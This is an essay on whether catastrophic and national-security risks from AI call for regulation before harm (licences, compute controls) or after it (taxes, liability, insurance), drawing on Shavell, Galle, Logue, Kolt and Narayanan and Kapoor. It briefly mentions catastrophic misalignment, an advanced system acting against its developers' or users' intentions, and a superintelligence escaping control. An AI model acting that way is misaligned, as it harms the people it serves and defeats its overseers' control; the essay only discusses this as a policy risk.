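# Ex Ante versus Ex Post Regulation for Catastrophic and National-Security Risks

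## Acting before harm and acting after it

Ex ante and ex post regulation are two ways for a state to control activities that can hurt bystanders. Ex ante regulation (Latin for "from before") sets rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as licences, required tests, caps and bans. Ex post regulation ("from after") imposes consequences after harm or a violation, chiefly damages and fines. A building code is ex ante, and a lawsuit by the family of someone who died in a fire is ex post. The two often govern the same activity. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration enforces safety standards for prescription drugs in advance, while state courts award damages to patients injured by a drug.

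Economists and lawyers have debated whether to regulate before harm occurs or after it since at least the 1980s, mostly with pollution, faulty products and road accidents in mind. For these harms, economists tend to favour making firms pay for the damage they cause and letting them decide how to prevent it. Many people who accept this for ordinary business make an exception for threats to national security and for catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm so large that no firm or insurer, and perhaps no state, could compensate for it. In AI policy, this exception now supports proposals to control the most powerful systems before they hurt anyone. People disagree about whether the exception is sound and how far it extends.

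### Putting a price on harm

The economic argument starts from externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and aren't compensated. The classic example is factory smoke, which the economist Arthur Pigou used in 1920 (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). According to the legal scholar Logue (2016), in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, a factory owner who suffers only a small part of the damage from the smoke will spend too little on filters and make too many goods.

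Pigou proposed a corrective tax, a charge on an activity equal to its expected external harm. Fines and damages awards can have a similar effect. These price instruments make harm costly but let the firm decide whether and how to continue the activity.

Logue gives the example of a product that explodes once in every 100,000 units and does $10 million of harm each time, so the expected harm is $100 per unit. The state can tax every unit $100, or it can wait until a unit explodes and let the victims sue for $10 million. A firm that plans ahead will treat the risk of that lawsuit as a cost of $100 per sale. If both approaches work as intended, they give the firm the same reason to make the product safer.

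To set the tax, officials have to estimate the harm before they have seen any of it. A court that awards damages has the easier job of measuring harm that has already happened, but the firm must then be able to pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay for the harm it causes. A company with $2 million in assets cannot lose more than $2 million, so it treats the threat of a $10 million judgment as a cost of only $20 per unit. It would still face the full amount of a $100 per unit tax.

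Damages also depend on which liability rule the courts apply. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. Negligence is the dominant rule, and the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Of the two, only strict liability makes a firm take full account of the harm it risks by doing more of an activity. Shavell shows that a firm under the negligence rule will tend to do too much, because it owes nothing for accidents as long as it takes reasonable care.

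### Timing and form

Instead of setting a price, the state can require or forbid certain conduct and punish violations heavily enough that breaking the rule and paying the penalty makes no business sense. The choice between a price and a command is separate from the choice between acting before harm and acting after it, so together they give four groups of instruments.

| | Price: the firm may carry on if it pays | Command: the state requires or forbids |
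|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Corrective tax | Licence, required test, cap or ban |
| After harm | Damages, or a fine that depends on the harm done | Order to shut down or withdraw a product after an incident |

Late commands, which require action after harm has occurred, are the easiest group to forget. One already in force is the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images once someone notifies them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, classes such takedown duties as responses to harm. Removing an image does not undo the injury that prompted the removal, but it may well prevent another.

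Real instruments do not always fit into a single category. Logue even calls the split between prices and commands a false dichotomy. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, for instance, officials fix the total amount of pollution, which is a command, and firms then trade permits to pollute, which puts a price on each tonne.

A fine can punish either causing harm or simply breaking a rule. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes three points at which the law can intervene: before an act, after the act but regardless of harm, and after harm. The state can refuse a nuclear power plant permission to operate, fine a hotel for running without sprinklers whether or not a fire occurs, or let injured guests sue after a fire. The sprinkler fine is ex post in the sense that it follows a violation, but its purpose is to enforce a rule that applies before any harm.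 A reader therefore has to look at what triggers a statute's fines, because their presence alone is a poor guide to whether the statute is preventive.

### Whether a tax is early or late

Some papers classify corrective taxes as ex post regulation and others as ex ante. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is an influential paper on how governments could steer AI through the computing power used to train and run models. It states that policymakers have often preferred ex post mechanisms for externalities, gives "a tax, fine, or penalty" as examples, and cites an earlier article by the legal scholar Brian Galle in support. But Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015) classifies corrective taxes as ex ante, because governments usually impose them before or during the harmful activity, whereas tort awards (damages in a civil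 suit for injury) come afterward.

Much of the difference depends on whether timing is measured from the act or from the harm. A carbon tax falls due after a company emits the gas but before most of the damage that the gas will do, and the government can collect it without anyone having to find a victim. The table measures timing from the harm, and on that basis Galle's classification is the better one.

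The argument of Sastry and colleagues depends little on the label, though. It needs a contrast between measures that let an activity go ahead at a cost and measures that stop it in advance, and a tax belongs with the former whenever it is paid. Faivre and Cen, who broadly favour taxing AI, acknowledge that a firm may treat a tax as a fee and continue as before, so long as continuing is profitable. They see this as both a strength and a weakness, since an outright ban may be too strong a response. A licence, by contrast, forbids the activity until the applicant has shown that it is safe enough. For a harm that a society could not survive even once, the important distinction is between charging for an activity and forbidding it until someone has shown it to be safe.

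### How a later payment changes earlier conduct

Ex post regulation can change what firms do before anyone is hurt. A manufacturer that expects to pay for explosions caused by its product has a reason to redesign it now. Logue observes that in a sense all regulation takes effect ex ante, because that is when the firm makes its decisions. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise treat tort liability as partly preventive, since the threat of damages gives companies a reason to avoid the harm.

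So both camps want to change behaviour before anything goes wrong. They disagree about when the state should act, and on what evidence. A licensing office or a tax authority acts on expected harm, which somebody has to estimate. A court awarding damages acts on harm that has occurred. Shavell argues that the less the state knows about the danger of an activity, compared with the people engaged in it, the stronger the case for intervening late, because the harm itself is evidence of how dangerous the activity was. If the state knows more than they do, the argument runs in reverse. His example is an insecticide that officials know to be carcinogenic and its user does not: the threat of a later penalty will not deter someone who sees no danger. (Officials could also just tell the user, as he notes, where that is feasible and cheap.)

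Software adds a stage that older debates mostly lacked. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) divides an algorithm's life into the periods before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment, and calls rules for the middle period "ex-interim". A regulator can test a trained lending model on sample applications before a lender uses it on real customers, whereas a human loan officer's judgment is hard to inspect before the officer starts making decisions. Such a test is still ex ante because it comes before any harm, but it requires much less foresight than a rule written before the model existed.

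Gillis and colleagues also distinguish the stage a rule governs from the stage at which officials check compliance. For example, a law might forbid lenders to train models on certain personal data. An official could check this when granting a licence, in an assessment just before launch, or only in an audit after complaints come in. The rule is ex ante in all three cases. Auditing after complaints costs less because most lenders are never audited, but it catches violations only after the model has been used on real people. That delay is tolerable in lending but much less so where the first failure might be catastrophic.

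### Which harms favour which approach

Curl and Rozenshtein give the most usable short account of how to choose between acting before harm and acting after it in the case of AI. Their account is a framework for legislators and does not test how different regimes have performed. They first argue that acting beforehand is worth more when the harm cannot be undone. Voters cannot "un-vote" an election that a disinformation campaign has swung, and money cannot restore a life. But the harms of a technology with so many uses are hard to predict, so early rules are likely to restrict harmless conduct. Waiting lets a society learn from what goes wrong and adjust, but people get hurt in the meantime.

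A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a fake video that spreads in the last days of a campaign, can also do its damage before any court or agency can respond. Slower harms, such as the erosion of public trust in information or the long-run effects of a biased lending system, leave more time to correct them.

Early rules and later remedies also differ in who bears the cost first. Developers pay to comply with early rules and typically pass the cost on to their customers. Under later remedies, victims bear the losses first and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. People may never recover anything if they cannot afford a lawyer, or if they belong to a large group in which each person has lost too little to justify a suit, even if the total is large. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that an effective regime will probably need some combination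 of prevention and response.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) considers similar factors but treats speed differently. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long there is to intervene. The potential consequences depend on the harm's reach, duration and reversibility. If a harm is urgent but each incident stays fairly local, the paper prioritizes containing it quickly. If the harm is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, the paper prioritizes assessment before deployment, while still calling for readiness to intervene afterwards. This seems right as far as it goes. Speed is a reason for prevention only if the harm happens too fast for any feasible response and is bad enough to justify restricting everyone in advance.

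Irreversibility alone does not show that the law should act before harm occurs. Every fatal road accident is irreversible, yet the law handles a great deal of bad driving through damages. Shavell suggests several reasons for this. The victim of a car accident often knows who caused it, and the driver often has enough assets or insurance to pay. Penalising all dangerous behaviour before it hurt anyone would also, on his rough guess, mean at least a thousand times as many cases as the courts now hear. A catastrophe differs from a car crash more in size than in irreversibility. If the harm is large enough, nobody can pay for it, and the threat of having to pay becomes a weak deterrent.

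### Three positions

People who think about these risks have drawn three main conclusions. One is to rely on prices, using taxes, fines and damages to make companies pay for the costs their technologies impose, even when those technologies are novel. As an example of a tax on AI, Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity use of data centres. Faivre and Cen see taxation as a complement to other rules.

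Regulators can also try to prevent harm. Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls on compute for risks that later remedies cannot adequately address, particularly harms too large for anyone to compensate.

The remaining position is to keep liability but make it work before harm occurs, mainly through insurance. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to charge risky clients more. Logue argues that liability insurance thereby turns an ex post remedy into a form of ex ante regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and finds promise in compulsory insurance that would push the industry to pool its safety expertise. It also concedes that insurance has the same limits as the liability law it depends on, so it is poorly suited to diffuse harms, "long-tail"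 harms, for which claims emerge only long after the event, and harms that nobody can trace to a responsible party.

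## The case for relying on taxes, fines and liability

Economists like prices mainly because a price lets the state reduce a harm without knowing how to prevent it. Once Pigou's charge makes smoke an expense like wages or rent, a factory's managers can decide whether to fit a filter, change the fuel, produce less or close. If customers will pay a price that covers the damage, the goods are presumably worth the harm; otherwise, Logue points out, the factory will eventually be put to some other use.

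It matters what the charge falls on. A Pigouvian tax, as the economist Fullerton (2001) defines it, applies to the pollutant and not to the factory's output, at a rate equal to the damage that one more unit of pollution does. A tax on each tonne of steel would give a mill a reason to make less steel but no reason to make it more cleanly. (Taxes on computing power face a similar difficulty, because compute is only a stand-in for harm.)

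### Two firms and one mandate

Suppose two firms would each cause $100 of harm. Preventing it would cost firm A $40 and firm B $160.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does the harm | Does the harm | $200 |
| Liability, or a tax equal to the harm | Spends $40 on prevention | Does the harm and pays $100 | $140 |
| Mandate to prevent | Spends $40 on prevention | Spends $160 on prevention | $200 |

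Under liability, A prevents its harm and B pays for the harm it causes. The mandate wastes $60 on B, which has to spend $160 to avoid $100 of harm. With these numbers, the mandate costs society as much as having no rule, though it moves the cost from bystanders to the firms. A regulator who knew both firms' costs could order only A to act and get the same result as liability. But B would have to reveal its costs, and if reporting high costs earns an exemption, A has a reason to report high costs too. Liability avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know either firm's costs.

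Fullerton reports that much of the environmental economics literature finds incentives more cost-effective than commands. The advantage comes from differences between firms, so it shrinks when firms are alike. If B could prevent its harm for $60, the mandate would work as well as liability. Logue accepts commands for precautions that are worthwhile for nearly everyone, such as seat belts and safe wiring, and bans for a few products too dangerous for anyone to sell, such as metal-tipped lawn darts.

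In this example, B's neighbours get hurt under the efficient outcome. The argument for accepting this depends on two assumptions, that $100 makes up for their loss and that B has $100 to give them. Both are reasonable for a dented car but get much harder to defend as the harm grows.

Shavell makes the general argument. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the firm pays *x*, plus *h* if there is an accident, so its own expected cost is also *x + p(x)h* and it chooses that level of care. The court needs to observe only *h*. Under negligence the court must also work out the best level of care and establish how much care the firm took. Strict liability also encourages precautions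 that no court could check, such as a driver looking often in the rear-view mirror.

This result assumes that damages equal the harm, that the firm can pay them and is risk-neutral, and that victims cannot affect the danger. Shavell shows that when victims also decide how much to expose themselves, no liability rule based only on care leads everyone to behave optimally. Liability is therefore imperfect even in theory, but the court needs very little information to make it work.

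### Fines when most violations go unseen

The argument so far assumes that the firm always gets caught. If it might not, the standard correction is to set the fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of being caught, a rule that goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm and the authorities detect one in four. A fine of $10 million would have an expected cost of only $2.5 million, so a firm that gained $3 million from the violation would go ahead. A fine of $40 million brings the expected cost back up to $10 million. On average, the firm then pays one $40 million fine for every four violations, which together do $40 million of harm.

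The rule appeals to governments with small budgets because, in theory, they can make up for having fewer inspectors by imposing larger fines. If they caught one violation in a hundred, the fine would be $1 billion.

But few firms have $1 billion. A firm with $15 million in assets could pay for the $10 million harm in full if detection were certain. With detection at 25 percent, its expected loss is at most a quarter of its assets, or $3.75 million, so the threat of a fine won't persuade it to spend $5 million on preventing the harm. Weak detection thus makes firms judgment-proof against harms they could otherwise pay for.

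### Why information favours waiting

Officials who set a tax in advance must predict the harm that a court could later measure. They must also choose a discount rate, the rate at which future losses count for less than present ones, and Logue notes that this choice can be controversial. Predicting too much or too little harm does harm of its own. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur* (2017) gives the example of a carbon tax, which needlessly hurts coal plants, their workers and their customers if it is too high and lets too much carbon into the air if it is too low.

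If the government waits until harm occurs before it imposes a penalty, the firm, rather than the regulator, has to guess in advance how much to spend on safety. Logue argues that a large firm usually guesses better because it knows its own operations and can draw on its insurer's knowledge of past losses. But a couple who run a small roadside hotel, however well they run it, may have little idea what a fire could do to their guests, so he thinks it sensible for a fire code to require sprinklers. The case for waiting is strongest for sophisticated companies that know more about the danger than the government does and have the assets to pay for the harm.

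### Galle's attack on waiting

Galle wrote *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* against what he saw as a consensus in favour of acting late. He grants that late rules use better information when firms differ, but he argues that commentators overlook the drawbacks of delay, especially when firms have limited liability.

A manager may profit from a risk now and leave before the penalty arrives, so even a company with ample assets can behave as though it were judgment-proof. Logue accepts that this is a serious limitation of delayed penalties, since a short-sighted executive would find it hard to ignore a tax or an order that applies today. Delay also gives companies time to lobby against the penalty. For example, The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating Before Harms Occur*, a summary of Galle's work, cites some experts' view that the bank HSBC escaped prosecution over alleged money laundering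 because full punishment would have had wide economic effects.

Galle also argues that the information problem is smaller than it looks. In the exploding-product example, the average expected harm is $100 per unit. If the careful makers' version does $40 of expected harm and the careless makers' version does $160, a regulator who cannot tell them apart will tax every unit $100. The careful makers will pay $60 too much per unit and the careless ones $60 too little. Worse, as Logue explains, a maker who improves its design still pays the industry average, so the careful makers have a reason to spend less on safety.

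Galle's remedy is to set a few prices instead of one. His simulations assume that the loss from mispricing depends on the gap between the price a firm faces and the social benefit of correcting its harm, and that the government can assign each firm to the closest of several prices. According to Logue, three prices left only a quarter of the loss that a single price caused, but The Regulatory Review reports that two or three categories cut the loss by as much as 90 percent. Both figures are plausible. If firms' harms are spread evenly over a range, and the loss grows with the square of the gap, then two prices leave a quarter of the loss and three leave a ninth. Further prices would gain little, and Galle suspects that courts, which try to fit the price exactly to each defendant, spend too much on precision.

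Charging firms different prices only works if the regulator sorts them correctly. Galle's example is a junk food tax that charges more for a box of Twinkies than for a single one, because a box is more likely to lead to a binge. The safety of a design is harder to see than the size of a package, and Logue warns that if enough careless makers pass as careful, several prices could do more harm than one. The simulations also deal with differences between firms, so they help less when nobody knows the overall size of the danger. A regulator who is wrong about the average by a factor of ten will get every category wrong too.

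### Logue's reply

Logue disputes that the consensus exists. He writes that economists agree on using prices, but not on imposing them after harm occurs, and that the argument for waiting holds only under particular conditions. He then tries to strengthen ex post penalties where Galle finds them weakest.

He proposes countering lobbying with permanent compensation schemes like those for injured workers and people harmed by vaccines. These pay out automatically once a victim proves an injury, so companies have no new vote to influence. They also give a large group of people an interest in keeping the schemes. He would require firms to buy liability insurance to address the problems of short-sighted managers and firms that can't pay damages. Insurers already group clients by similar risk and charge each group its own premium, which is roughly what Galle wants regulators to do. He also thinks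 Galle undervalues precision, because money spent on measuring a victim's loss helps both to set the compensation and to show the injurer how much harm the conduct caused.

He concludes that the best policy often combines both approaches, for example a minimum safety standard plus damages. Prices imposed after the fact, such as damages, are most useful when firms are solvent and reasonably rational, or when they are fully insured.

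Galle and Logue disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and Galle has the stronger argument on catastrophic risks. Logue himself limits his argument to firms that can pay for the harm they cause, and a large enough harm would exceed any company's ability to pay. His answer to lobbying also looks weaker at that scale. Compensation schemes for workers and vaccines handle a steady flow of modest claims, but it's much less clear that a government would let an automatic payment ruin one of the country's largest companies, particularly if the economy depended on it. Logue's reply is largely sufficient, though, for harms that large firms can pay for.

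### Innovation without prior permission

American technology policy has its own version of the preference for acting after problems appear, best known by the name Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, gave it in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer argues that people should be free by default to try out new technologies and business models without asking first, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make the case. He thinks courts, existing consumer law and experience can deal with the problems that do appear. His view adds to the economists' argument the point that much of the burden of a licensing system may be invisible, since nobody can count the products that inventors never got to try.

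Thierer accepts precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harms, but only with compelling evidence that the harm is real and imminent, and he objects to basing policy on hypothetical worst cases. It is hard to see how anyone could provide that evidence for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent could agree with Thierer's exception in principle and never be able to invoke it, so much of the dispute is about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anything.

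### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply much of this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people keeping control of it. Part of their argument comes from Pigou. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety because others bore the cost, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves.

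Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these outcomes. But they also say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, and a state can only revoke a licence that it requires. The example therefore supports a mixture of market pressure and prior permission better than market pressure alone. They contrast it with social media, where it is very hard to trace a harm to a company's product, and neither markets nor regulators did much about such harms.

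Narayanan and Kapoor, however, favor resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working, over liability. They borrow a scheme from Marchant and Stevens that lists two early approaches, risk analysis and precaution, and two late ones, liability and resilience. Both pairs of writers think the early approaches suit AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to establish before people use a system. Liability suits it better, but courts may be unable to determine what caused a harm, and the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Although the scheme classes resilience as a late approach, most of the measures it requires are taken early: warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and better tools for the people who defend computer networks.

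They argue against relying on the AI model itself to prevent misuse, because a harmful request often looks the same as a harmless one. A persuasive email might be marketing or phishing, a fraud that tricks people into handing over passwords, depending on how the sender uses it. A model that refused all such requests would block a lot of honest work. They prefer defences such as email filters and secure browsers, which catch the fraud whoever wrote the email, and for biological weapons they would likewise put the defences around materials and equipment.

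They reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If only a few models survive, a flaw in one would also affect everything built on it. They also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

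### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

The 2025 essay concedes that market discipline has limits. A company might be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, because "it might take down civilization with it". The essay proposes preventing such concentrations of power through resilience and decentralisation. That proposal relies on market structure and gives up on deterrence for the firms that most worry advocates of early control.

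They also say the risk from bioweapons is real but not specific to AI. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, not that the risk is small. They leave military AI out of the analysis, so the essay settles little about national security. They accept that some measures they favour, such as open releases of models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever arrived, and they would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

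According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the argument also does not extend to laws against harms that AI is causing now, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still want strict rules on those harms.

The pair returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI's dangers emerge in ways that even its developers cannot foresee, and that this justifies keeping some products off the market. If he is right about the developers, the economists' case is weaker, because a firm cannot weigh risks it does not know about, however large the penalty.

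Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some early action, but they argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more it restricts people on the basis of anticipated harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. By this measure, they regard export controls on chips as modest, and voluntary testing before release as relatively mild and potentially useful, since it could give defenders time to prepare. Requiring a licence for each new model would need a stronger justification. As a warning, they cite the American government's restrictions on encryption software, which it imposed for fear of criminals. Courts and the executive later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

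Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. Advocates of compute controls argue that chips are one. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones by only months, so nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities only by that long.

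Their preferred model is the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download free automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders made them a standard protection. They acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a time, when teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect AI to cause similar disruption, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

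Their position depends on resilience, but governments have not built much of it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the joint work, sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". The 2026 essay, however, calls the policy response so far underwhelming and blames an American government that is bad at passing laws, funding them and coordinating its agencies. That weakens the case for relying on resilience instead of restrictions today, since an unfunded programme gives a hospital no protection. Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite lesson. They argue that a government that relies on restrictions has less reason to prepare, so a single breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train would do more damage.

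## The case for prevention when harm cannot be compensated

Logue defends penalties imposed after the harm only for firms that can pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984) had set out a more general test in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, in which four factors decide whether liability or safety rules will control a risk better: whether the state or the firm knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

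Liability usually has the advantage in knowledge and administrative costs, because firms tend to know more than officials about the risks they create, and courts act only after someone is hurt. Advance rules seem better when a firm can't pay for the harm or nobody will sue it. Shavell thought the law already broadly follows this pattern. It leaves everyday accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulates many activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

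For catastrophic risks from AI, developers' greater knowledge of their models still favours liability over regulation by officials. The cost of running a regulatory system matters less than usual, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The case for early control therefore rests mainly on the risk that developers would escape lawsuits or lack the assets to pay for the harm.

The legal scholar Kolt (2024) uses AI coding tools to show why victims may go uncompensated. When a faulty tool produces bad code, most of the loss falls on people who run the finished program, who may never have used the tool. They would struggle to trace the flaw to the tool's developer, partly because the programmers who failed to check the code may be liable themselves. Many will have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. And if much of the economy uses the flawed software, the total loss may exceed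 what the developer or its insurer could pay. Kolt concludes that AI developers bear only a fraction of the harm they may cause, and that competition makes this worse because a company that spends heavily on safety risks falling behind one that doesn't.

### How limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful

In the model in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), judgment-proof people and firms take too little care and also take up dangerous activities they ought to leave alone. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

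Let *x* again be the firm's spending on care and *p(x)* the chance of an accident. If an accident causes harm *L*, the socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A firm whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* will minimize *x + p(x)A*. Each extra dollar of care is therefore worth less to the firm than to society.

To illustrate the size of the gap with invented numbers, suppose that a disaster would cost *L* = $10 trillion, that the firm is worth *A* = $1 trillion, and that the yearly chance of disaster is *p(x) = 0.02/(1 + x)*, where *x* is the firm's yearly spending on safety in billions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing runs a 2 percent risk, and each further billion lowers the risk by less than the one before. Setting the derivative of the firm's expected cost to zero gives *(1 + x)² = 0.02A*, with *A* in billions. The firm therefore spends $3.5 billion a year, which leaves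 a yearly risk of 0.45 percent. Replacing *A* with *L* gives the best level of spending for society, $13.1 billion a year, which leaves a risk of 0.14 percent.

| Firm's assets ($ billion) | Yearly safety spending ($ billion) | Yearly chance of disaster | Spending plus expected harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | 0 | 2 percent | 200 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.45 percent | 48 |
| 4,000 | 7.9 | 0.22 percent | 30 |
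| 10,000 | 13.1 | 0.14 percent | 27 |

The $1 trillion firm spends nearly $10 billion a year less than it should, which raises expected harm by about $30 billion a year. Shavell proves that the pattern in the table holds generally under strict liability. Below some level of assets an injurer takes no care, and above it care rises with assets. But the size of the gap depends on the curve. If a few cheap measures removed nearly all the danger, even a firm with few assets would have reason to take them.

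Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing. Under strict liability, care only lowers the firm's chance of having to pay. In the illustration, due care costs $13.1 billion a year. The $1 trillion firm would still choose to be negligent, since the lower safety spending it would choose plus its expected liability comes to only $7.9 billion a year. But a firm worth more than $2.5 trillion would take full care under negligence, while under strict liability it would do so only if it were worth the whole $10 trillion.

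That advantage may not hold in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a negligent firm can often avoid paying for accidents that would have happened even if it had been careful. When they add this defence to the model, a firm like the one in the illustration spends what it would under strict liability. Courts would also struggle to define due care for a new technology.

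### Precautions that make a disaster smaller

Some precautions reduce the damage from an accident rather than its probability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan give lifeboats and safety belts as examples. An AI example might be barriers that stop a failure in one network from spreading to others. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that, with precautions of this kind, a firm with limited assets will take either the best level of care or none.

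Suppose a disaster has a fixed 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, and that spending $5 billion a year on containment would cut the loss from $10 trillion to $2 trillion. For society, containment is well worth the cost because it saves an expected $40 billion a year. But a firm worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing from spending the $5 billion. Containment pays only for a firm worth more than $3 trillion, even though a firm worth just over $2 trillion could cover the damages from a contained disaster.

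This may be the more worrying result for catastrophic risk. Liability gives a firm some reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it, but no reason to pay for measures that would make the disaster less severe if the firm would still go bankrupt.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also find an opposite effect. Some firms will spend too much on safety because they pay for it out of funds that victims could later claim, so part of each dollar comes at the victims' expense. This effect can be tiny. In the illustration above, it would add about $2 million to a yearly safety budget of $3.5 billion.

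### What safety rules do not fix

If the firm won't spend $13.1 billion on safety, the state can order it to. Shavell warns that this corrects the firm's level of care but not its incentive to take up the activity, since a firm that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the danger that remains. In the illustration, expected harm is about $14 billion a year even with the best level of care, and the firm would bear only a tenth of it. Suppose the activity earns the firm $20 billion a year before safety costs and benefits no one else. The firm will go ahead because its own costs are less than $15 billion, even though the full cost to society is $27 billion.

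This argument supports letting a regulator refuse permission altogether, or charging the firm each year for the expected harm, which a trillion-dollar company could afford. The argument depends on the firm keeping all the gains. But customers often gain far more from a new technology than its inventors earn. If that is true of AI, a firm may be too reluctant to go ahead rather than too eager.

Shavell considers several remedies besides compulsory insurance and finds fault with each. The state can require a minimum level of assets, but this excludes firms that would be willing to pay for the risk they create. A chemical plant that might do $2 million of harm, with an expected loss of only $100,000, shouldn't need $2 million in assets to open. A minimum of $10 trillion would exclude every AI developer. Courts can make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, but this helps only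 if the parent has enough money and can control what the subsidiary does. The threat of prison can deter managers who have little to fear from their company's bankruptcy, but imprisonment is expensive for the state.

### Why a larger fine does not help

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan showed that a firm that escapes lawsuits has different incentives from a firm that cannot pay. Economists had long treated the two as versions of the same problem, since both pay less than the harm they do. But a firm with a one-in-four chance of facing liability pays a quarter of the harm on average, whether the harm is large or small. A firm with $1 trillion in assets pays in full for any harm up to $1 trillion and nothing for the part above that.

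The larger fines that Becker's rule prescribes help offset the chance that a firm escapes a lawsuit, but they cannot make the firm pay more than its assets. If *a* is the probability that the firm faces liability, *D* is the amount it would owe, and *A* is the value of its assets, the firm expects to pay *a* times the smaller of *D* and *A*. Raising *D* increases the expected payment only until *D* reaches *A*.

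The two problems can also occur together. If the trillion-dollar firm in the illustration had an even chance of escaping suit, it would act as though it had $500 billion at stake. Its safety spending would fall from $3.5 billion to $2.2 billion a year, the yearly risk would rise to 0.63 percent, and no fine, however large, would undo the change. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call punitive damages the typical remedy for defendants who often escape suit. These damages could still influence such a firm if courts imposed them for accidents small enough for it to survive.

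Legislatures sometimes limit the money available for compensation by capping liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite the American Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which capped an onshore facility's liability at $350 million. Such a cap weakens a rich company's incentive to take precautions, much as a lack of assets would.

### Harm that money cannot repair

The argument so far treats harm as a sum of money that the responsible party may be unable to pay. But even a firm with unlimited funds could not compensate for some harms.

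Courts put a price on death. American awards depend heavily on what the victim would have earned, so they tend to be low for children and old people. The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks paid families an average of about $2 million for each death. When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a safety measure is worthwhile, it values each life saved at more than $13 million, a figure economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for about 500,000 deaths at the fund's rate or about 75,000 at the department's, but none of that money would compensate the people who died.

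Kolt imagines attackers exploiting a flaw in AI systems that control aviation to carry out an attack on the scale of September 11 or worse, which sets off a devastating international conflict. Kolt argues that no sum of money could make up for that, so the only sensible course is to try to prevent it. The response to the 2001 attacks gives further reason to doubt that damages would be an adequate remedy. Within two weeks, Congress limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage, because it feared that lawsuits would bankrupt the industry.

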